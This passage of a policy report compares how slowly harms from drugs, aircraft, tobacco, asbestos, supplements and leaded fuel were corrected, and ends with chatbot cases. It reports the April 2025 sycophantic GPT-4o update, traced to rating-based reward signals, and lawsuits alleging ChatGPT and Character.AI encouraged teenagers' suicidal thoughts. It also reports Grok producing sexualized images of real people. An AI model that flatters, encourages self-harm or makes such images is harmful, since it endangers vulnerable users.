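The FDA could withdraw a drug's approval, but at the time it could not order a company to change a label. It therefore had to negotiate with Merck, and the label did not include the heart attack results until April 2002. In a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, patients taking the drug had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking a placebo. Merck then withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first trial. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000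 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from a smaller group of patients, and Merck disputed the estimate.

Case reports helped little here. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. A doctor is much more likely to report a bowel obstruction that occurs a few days after a vaccination. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety changes to labels and to require further studies after approval.

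### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Aviation regulation also developed partly in response to disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA, so it can investigate accidents without having to defend the FAA's decisions.

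On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's approval.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes what happened next. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it judges both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but it quotes many records from the time. Investigators linked the crash to the sensor within about a week. On 7 November the FAA told pilots to respond with an existing emergency procedure. It had deleted the name MCAS from its draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots. Boeing described the system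 to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

By then the FAA had decided that Boeing must change the design, but it still had to decide whether the aircraft could keep flying in the meantime. In early December the agency's engineers estimated that without a fix there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life. They expected the fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

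That decision looks less reckless given the risk over those few months. The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years, or one every two years, was for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying, so the estimate implied only a 2% or 3% chance of another crash before July. But the engineers had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA about this.

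The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before the crash, and that day's crew had recovered with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. One of the two known emergencies had therefore ended in a crash. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but if half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give about one crash before July.

Exposure to the risk kept growing during the delay because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the crash, increasing the fleet by more than half, to 387. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the accident to members of Congress as a "one-off".

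On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Within two days China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. On the evening of 12 March the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two crashes and evidence from the wreckage that the flaps had been in the position that allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

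The FAA needed no new law or technology to ground the 737 MAX, and it could have done so in November 2018. It had acted faster with the Boeing 787. In January 2013 it grounded the American fleet nine days after the first of two battery failures, although nobody had died and investigators did not finish their work until late 2014. Pilots could not be blamed for a burning battery, but after the Lion Air crash both Boeing and the FAA put too much emphasis on the crew, according to House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff. American car makers had once blamed drivers in much the same way.

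Fixing the 737 MAX took much longer than grounding it. In November 2018 a Boeing official told pilots that the software change might take about six weeks. The FAA did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020.

### What made quick correction possible

The harms from RotaShield and the 787 were easier to correct than those in the slower cases. They were acute, so people could connect them with their cause while the product was still new. Sudden deaths among workers had likewise prompted quick bans on leaded gasoline, while the slow harm to children had not. The harms also came from named products with known manufacturers, whereas a regulator could not identify the source of the lead in a child's blood.

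Mandatory reporting matters because individual doctors and airlines rarely see enough cases to notice a pattern. Thalidomide caused unusual and obvious injuries, but doctors in countries without a reporting system took years to link them to the drug. Companies had a duty to report when Vioxx was sold, but its harm looked like ordinary illness, so only a well-designed comparison could expose it.

Regulators could also suspend a product before they had full proof of harm. This is easiest when people can manage without the product for a while. American infants could wait until the next rotavirus season for the vaccine, and airlines could fly other aircraft. All of these advantages applied to the 737 MAX, including a regulator with the power to ground it, but it still flew for more than four months after the first crash.

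## Known harms that no authority could act on

Some regulators have concluded that a product was harming people, then found that they could not lawfully restrict it. This is a mandate gap, where people know about a harm but no public body has workable legal power to act on it. Surgeon General Cumming described one in 1925, when he told the conference on leaded gasoline that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over the additive. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to ground the 737 MAX but was slow to use it.

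Sometimes no agency has jurisdiction over a harmful product. In other cases the legal power exists but is unworkable, because an agency must prove more than it realistically can, or because one agency can declare a product dangerous while another controls what goes into it. The harm may already have been detected and accepted as real in such cases, but the correction lag continues because nobody can make a decision that survives in court.

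### Tobacco and the drug law

In 1996 the FDA issued rules limiting the sale, distribution and advertising of tobacco, especially to minors. The agency argued that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, nicotine, and so came under the law it already enforced, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) explains. Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the agency.

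In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, no Supreme Court justice doubted that tobacco was harmful. Justice O'Connor (2000) began the majority opinion by calling tobacco deaths "one of the most troubling public health problems" facing the country. But the majority ruled against the FDA, partly because the agency had denied having authority over tobacco ever since its creation, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws assuming it had none. The FDA's strong evidence of harm also counted against it. The drug law required products to be safe for their intended use, so the majority reasoned that the agency would have to ban cigarettes, which Congress clearly did not want.

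Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009 and told it to reissue most of the 1996 rules. The rules took effect in June 2010, fourteen years after the agency first issued them. The law still forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

E-cigarettes reached the American market around 2007. The FDA first tried to block their import as unapproved drug devices, but a federal appeals court stopped it in 2010 because the sellers did not claim that their products treated anything. The agency then had to start again under the 2009 tobacco law, which covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco immediately but required a further rule before the FDA could regulate other tobacco products. High school students took up vaping in the meantime, and the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey recorded their numbers.

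| Year | High school students who had vaped in the past 30 days | What the FDA could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | It announced that it would regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco |
| 2014 | 13.4% | It proposed the rule |
| 2015 | 16.0% | It still had no rule in force |
| 2016 | 11.3% | The rule took effect in August |
| 2018 | 20.8% | It had the power to remove unauthorized products |
| 2019 | 27.5% | The same |
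| 2024 | 7.8% | The same, with a few dozen products authorized |

Student vaping rose about tenfold before the FDA had any power over e-cigarettes. If they had spread more slowly, fewer teenagers would have been exposed during the five years of rulemaking, which is a point in favor of slower change. But the highest rates came after 2016, when the FDA already had authority. In 2017 it gave companies until 2022 to apply for authorization and let them keep selling until then. A federal judge shortened the deadline after pediatricians sued. The agency had some reason to hesitate, since vaping is probably much less dangerous than smoking and helps some adults quit. It also faced thousands of products that had entered the market while it had no authority. The survey changed its methods during these years, which could explain small differences between years but not the large rise and later fall.

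### Asbestos and the "least burdensome" rule

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA clear authority over asbestos by letting it restrict or ban chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. By the mid-1960s the physician Irving Selikoff had already documented high rates of lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, among insulation workers. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency concluded in 1986 that the risk was unreasonable, and in 1989 it issued a staged ban on most asbestos products.

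The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos was toxic. But the law required the agency to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". A ban was the most burdensome measure, so the EPA had to show that no milder one, such as warning labels or limits on use, would be adequate. Instead, it had compared a complete ban with no further regulation. The five alternatives it had examined were all bans and differed only in their dates.

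Smith wanted the agency to begin with the mildest measure and calculate the costs and benefits of each step up. The law listed seven kinds of measure, so an agency considering 30 products could face 210 such calculations, and opponents could challenge any of them in court.

The EPA's own estimates also weakened its case. It estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The whole rule would save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the agency hoped to prevent. Because the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in one rule, the weak case for banning pipe also put the ban on brakes at risk.

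The EPA had counted only the lives it would save before 2000, although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. Smith criticized this because a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the period ended. A longer period would have helped the agency, but Smith also held that it should discount future lives as it discounted future costs, from the time the disease appeared rather than the time of exposure. Discounting this way makes it harder to justify preventing diseases that take longer to develop. At a discount rate of 3%, a death prevented in 30 years counts as about 0.41 of a death prevented today.

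The ruling sent the rule back to the EPA, which could have tried again one product at a time but did not. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* explains that the 1989 rule still banned a few minor products and any new uses of asbestos. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the chemicals law a "dead letter" because the agency stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals after this defeat. Britain banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in common use, in 1999.

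Americans nevertheless almost stopped using asbestos. Consumption fell from about 800,000 metric tons in 1973 to a few hundred tons a year by the early 2020s, and much of this decline came before the 1989 rule. Workplace limits became stricter, and manufacturers faced enormous claims after the Fifth Circuit let an insulation worker win damages in 1973. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) credits that case with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. The gap was therefore in one agency's power to ban asbestos, and juries and workplace regulators brought about much of the decline. They acted late, however, and the lawsuits mostly compensated people who were already ill.

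### The ban of 2024 and its narrow escape

Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome", told the EPA to judge whether a risk was unreasonable without considering cost, and required it to review existing chemicals by set deadlines. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, including diaphragms for making chlorine, sheet gaskets in chemical plants and some brake parts. Some chlorine plants have up to twelve years to convert.

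In June 2025 the EPA, under new leadership, told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider parts of the rule banning chrysotile asbestos, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm. It dropped that plan three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). When the court heard the case in June 2026, the government's lawyer argued that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. This account comes from ADAO (2026), a campaign group that had sued because it considered the rule too weak.

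On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban without deciding whether the ban was lawful. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, found that neither the chemical industry groups nor the union and health campaigners had properly shown that the rule injured any of their members. The ban remains in force, 40 years after the EPA first found the risk unreasonable. It does not cover the asbestos already in American buildings, which Gelman notes is still unregulated.

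Another ruling suggests the gap in the EPA's authority may be reopening. In September 2026 a different panel of the same court threw out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that has killed workers and consumers. The EPA had judged the chemical's overall risk, but the judges held that the law required it to judge each use separately and consider workers' protective equipment. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests this decision could disrupt the EPA's work as much as the 1991 ruling did. The judges in the asbestos case declined to discuss the implications for other rules, so the chrysotile ban survived without an endorsement of the method behind it.

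### Ephedra and the supplement law

Companies must show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, but the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let them sell supplements without approval. The FDA could remove a supplement only after proving that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk."

Ephedra, a plant extract, was popular for weight loss and energy. It contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate. In 1997 the FDA proposed to limit the dose and require warnings, relying largely on reports from users and doctors. Congress's auditors criticized the evidence behind the dose limit, and the agency withdrew most of the proposal in 2000. The FDA already restricted ephedrine in non-prescription medicines, but the law put ephedra products in a different category.

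The law also made the necessary proof hard to collect. Supplement makers did not have to report injuries, and Metabolife, the leading seller, did not hand over more than 13,000 customer complaints to the FDA until 2002, when it was under criminal investigation. Companies that sold vaccines, such as RotaShield, had to pass on injury reports as they arrived.

In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. Illinois, New York and California banned its sale that year, and the federal ban took effect in April 2004, seven years after the first proposal. A manufacturer persuaded a judge in Utah that the FDA had not proved low doses dangerous, but an appeals court restored the full ban in 2006. Later that year Congress required supplement makers to report serious injuries, but they still do not need approval to sell most supplements.

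The burden of proof was therefore difficult but possible to meet. Bechler's death made the existing scientific evidence about ephedra much harder to ignore, though it added little that was new.

### Leaded aviation fuel

The EPA could both judge the danger of leaded gasoline for cars and order the lead removed. For aircraft, the law splits these powers between the EPA, which decides whether lead from the engines endangers health, and the FAA, which sets fuel standards. Airliners burn lead-free jet fuel, but most of the roughly 175,000 active small aircraft with piston engines use a leaded gasoline known as 100LL. They burned about 180 million gallons of it in 2023, according to the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026).

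At the maximum lead content the specification allows, that fuel contains about 380 metric tons of lead, less than American cars emitted in a single day in 1973. But almost everyone else has stopped burning lead. These aircraft produced 70% of American lead emissions in 2017, according to a briefing by the EPA official Clarke (2023).

Friends of the Earth asked the EPA in 2006 to rule on whether lead from aircraft fuel was dangerous. The agency found that it was in October 2023, seventeen years later. EPA stated at the time that the finding did not ban or restrict leaded fuel. The finding did require EPA to propose emission standards for aircraft engines and the FAA to regulate the fuel. FAA (2023) responded that it would start work on a rule.

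The FAA plans to begin that rulemaking only in the second phase of its transition (AVweb, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). The first phase, which tests and compares fuels, should end in 2027, more than three years after the FAA promised a rule. Congress has set a target of removing lead by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, but the FAA has no firm schedule for the national changeover meant to meet it. The FAA's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive in July 2026 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

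The split also leads the FAA to notice the risks of changing the fuel more than the risks of keeping it, because the agency is responsible for engines and not for children's blood lead. In its plan, the FAA explains that health questions are outside its authority and refers readers to the EPA's finding. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that the draft plan hardly discussed the harm from leaded fuel or the consequences of a delay beyond 2030.

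But those risks are real. An engine that knocks or loses power in flight can kill people, and high-performance engines need high-octane fuel. Researchers had evaluated 279 experimental fuels before the current program began in 2014. The FAA has concluded that no unleaded fuel can replace 100LL in every aircraft without other changes. In 2026 it was testing or approving three candidates. One of them, G100UL, is approved for every airplane with a spark-ignition engine, but only four airports sold it that summer, and some owners have complained that it damages paint and seals. None of the three producers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, which is a problem for pilots who refuel at several airports and for small airports with only one tank.

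Much of the delay is therefore technical, and even a single agency with full power over the fuel might not have finished by now. But it could have set a binding date, which would have given fuel companies a reason to invest, as the prospect of controls on CFCs did for DuPont. California has set one, banning sales from 2031. In March 2026 its air regulator, CARB (2026), urged the FAA to begin rulemaking immediately.

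Congress meanwhile restricted some local action. Santa Clara County, California, stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports in 2022. A 2024 federal law set the 2030 target but also required the FAA to keep airports from restricting 100LL before then, unless a suitable replacement becomes available. The government wanted pilots to always have access to fuel their aircraft could use safely, but the provision stops a town near an airport from acting faster than the FAA.

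### How gaps arise and close

Some gaps arise because a law is older than the product. Congress wrote the drug law of 1938 with medicines in mind, and the FDA later had to argue that a cigarette was a medical device. Legislators create other gaps deliberately. They wrote exemptions for tobacco into the consumer product and chemicals laws of the 1970s, and in 1994 they freed supplements from the checks that apply to medicines. Courts can also create a gap by reading a law more narrowly than the agency does.

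American courts have had more freedom to do this since June 2024. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so clearly. A regulator that applies an old law to a new product, such as an AI system, is now more likely to lose in court.

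The end of *Chevron* deference did not cause the older gaps. The FDA lost its tobacco case while *Chevron* was in force, and the EPA lost its asbestos ban mainly because a court found its evidence and analysis inadequate. The end of deference can also hinder an agency that wants to regulate less. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a rule the EPA was preparing that year, which would let it leave particular uses and exposures out of its chemical evaluations. Judges no longer have to defer to the EPA's view that the law allows this.

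A new law usually gives an authority the power it lacked, and scandal often helps to pass it. The elixir deaths and thalidomide led to the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and General Motors' pursuit of Ralph Nader helped to produce the car safety laws of 1966. Companies sometimes support a new law too. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 tobacco law, and critics suspected it did so because the restrictions on advertising and new products would protect its lead. Companies that have opposed regulation for decades may also accept a national law because it is easier to follow than different rules in each state. By 2016 chemical manufacturers wanted a stronger federal law because states had begun to pass their own. DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs for similar reasons.

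Time alone did little to close these gaps. The EPA had essentially the same power over asbestos in 2015 as in 1992, and slower adoption of asbestos would not have changed that. Time did allow evidence, lawsuits and state laws to accumulate, and these gradually changed what Congress and the companies wanted.

### What narrow mandates protect

Industry groups see a narrow mandate as a protection. After the methylene chloride ruling, the American Chemistry Council argued that the law is meant for targeted, evidence-based rules and does not demand zero risk, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*. Regulators make mistakes, and a ban can destroy businesses or remove a product people need. About a quarter of American adults smoked in 2000, and it is also reasonable to think that elected legislators, rather than officials relying on a 1938 law, should decide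 how to regulate something so widely used.

The 1991 asbestos ruling gives the best evidence for the first part of this argument. The EPA had refused to weigh the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos. One likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, and the agency had estimated in another proceeding that PVC plants might cause as many as twenty cancer deaths a year without strict controls. The pipe ban would have saved about three lives in thirteen years. Replacement brakes without asbestos also might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos ones, according to a study the EPA had commissioned. Smith wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. He was right that a regulator should check the dangers of substitutes before banning anything.

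But a high standard of proof protects mainly against mistaken bans. Companies could take the EPA to court for banning asbestos pipe on poor evidence, and they won. Nobody had to calculate how many people would die because the agency gave up on banning brakes, insulation and everything else. The same standard that prevents some bans on harmless products also keeps more harmful products on sale. Which error does more harm depends on the product, and a law that imposes the same heavy burden on every ban does not account for that.

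Legislators can also limit an agency's powers without making them unworkable. The FDA may not ban cigarettes, but it can restrict how companies market them, and a company that wants to sell a new one must apply first. A court can leave a rule in force while the agency completes its analysis, and Smith could have done so with the part of the ban that covered asbestos brakes in new cars. He thought this part looked reasonable, since manufacturers had already developed safe substitutes for most of these brakes, and that he might have upheld it if the EPA had properly considered milder measures.

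## Chatbots that harmed their users

When a chatbot harms people, its maker can usually change it without waiting for a regulator, because the model runs on computers the company controls. OpenAI corrected one harmful change to ChatGPT in five days. Companies took much longer to respond to complaints that chatbots had deepened users' distress or encouraged them to harm themselves, and it is still unclear how much their changes have reduced the harm.

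### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model's answers could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

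During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. OpenAI says the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

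The tests before release missed the problem for a similar reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, as people might be expected to when a model flatters them. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. A longer trial of the same kind might not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the answers.

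Users noticed the problem almost at once. Anyone could recognize the praise as absurd, and users could compare the answers with those of the week before and post screenshots. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It could fix the model without recalling a product or persuading users to install anything. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

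Even so, the exposure was large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users. If all of them had the flattering version for four days, their combined exposure was about 5.5 million user-years.

### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI is the best-known companion chatbot service, a type of product people use for company or emotional support. It lets them talk with fictional and celebrity characters, including some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of using it. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had also used it heavily, died by suicide in February 2024. An earlier public warning came in March 2023, when a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot on another app.

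Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. The company promptly announced new safety measures, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, and announced more in December. But children could still use the characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and treated the app as a product, according to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents injured people. The ruling was procedural and did not establish that the app had caused the death.

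Character.AI made its larger change on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) gives the deadline as 25 November, which was thirteen months after Garcia sued and two years after Juliana's death. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, said that an age limit did not change the companies' incentives and that adults were vulnerable too.

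Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Google had a licensing deal with Character.AI and had rehired its founders. The settlements spared the families a trial, but also meant no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths. That same month, Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over such harms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

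Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but the company would have lost money even without any lawsuits. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

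The bankruptcy also threatened the changes the company had made. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general were concerned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the proposed sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

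On 2 December the company chose Smirks and Pangs, which is backed by a venture fund, as the buyer. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and that a judge still had to approve the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the chief executive describes the new owner as committed to upholding the platform's safety standards, but the attorneys general had asked for something firmer than a promise.

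### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its flattering update. The rollback therefore returned users to roughly the model he had been using. His parents sued on 26 August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them about these thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies the allegations and says his misuse of the product contributed to any harm.

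OpenAI responded on the day of the lawsuit with a blog post that promised better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so tests with only short exchanges could miss the danger. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September.

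GPT-4o stayed in use for much longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back after some users felt betrayed by the newer model's less flattering tone (Belli, 2026, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*). According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, it left the consumer app on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. A woman with epilepsy had died the day before, and her parents allege that GPT-4o had encouraged her to stop taking her medicine.

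The courts have moved slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so the parties could address shared evidence and legal questions together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was still settling which lawyers would lead the cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

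More families have since sued. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' unproven allegation that 23 days before his death he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. OpenAI had offered parental controls for almost seven months by then, but they work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts.

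On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, extending to AI an approach they had used against Meta (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had industry-leading protections for young users, and in August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. They also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026), which would slow AI research if they succeeded.

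### How common the problem is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though the groups may overlap.

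These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people at risk. Some of them may find a chatbot helpful. In a four-week experiment with 981 adults in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have led to heavier use instead.

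Rare problems are also hard to count. If a detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, it would add about 800,000 false cases a week, equal to two-thirds of OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning. It could also miss people who express themselves indirectly. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

Nobody outside the company can readily check chatbot conversations for harm. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, points out that researchers can collect public posts from a social network, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. An outside auditor has to ask users to donate their chats, which is slow, and the volunteers may not be typical users. The lawsuits over chatbots could make more evidence public, as lawsuits against Meta did.

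### The federal inquiry and the first laws

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI's owner and Meta, to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Such a study may help detect harms, but it does not itself require any company to change a product. A similar FTC study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from the orders for data in December 2020 to the report in September 2024.

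States acted sooner. A New York law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's followed on 1 January 2026, fourteen months after Garcia sued. California requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The California law probably covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, because it defines companion chatbots largely by whether they can meet a user's social needs.

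Fourteen months is very quick compared with the decades that leaded gasoline and cigarettes took. But California's law lets children keep using companion chatbots. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from any that were foreseeably capable of causing certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors. The law he signed also requires companies to report to the state each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports won't show whether the referrals helped.

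### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy to use Grok, a chatbot from X's owner, xAI, to edit pictures other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

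On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could misuse it, but subscribers still could. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Some weeks later, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced such images in many cases.

Regulators responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California began one on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act.

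Much of the necessary law already existed. Britain's Parliament had made it a crime in June 2025 to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers did not bring the offense into force until 6 February 2026. Ofcom also said that the law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The European Union went further and amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force in July and that the bans apply from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

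### Why the speeds differed

The dates in the table refer to the cases above. For the lawsuits, the harm is what the families allege.

| Case | Harm | Public report | First response | Binding rule on this harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Within days | 27 April 2025 | None |
| Character.AI and minors | November 2023 | October 2024 | October 2024, with open-ended chats ending in November 2025 | New York, November 2025; California, January 2026 |
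| ChatGPT and self-harm | April 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025, with parental controls in September | Probably the same laws |
| Grok images | Late December 2025 | Around the new year | 9 January 2026 | Britain, February 2026; EU, December 2026 |

Anyone could see the flattering answers and the altered photographs, while a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot showed mainly in private conversations. But visibility does not fully explain the difference, because X took about two weeks to announce a general restriction on images that were appearing publicly.

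The companies also had different amounts to lose from the changes. OpenAI lost little by restoring a version that people had been using the week before. Character.AI had to withdraw its main product from its youngest users when it was already losing money. X's first restriction left the feature available to paying customers.

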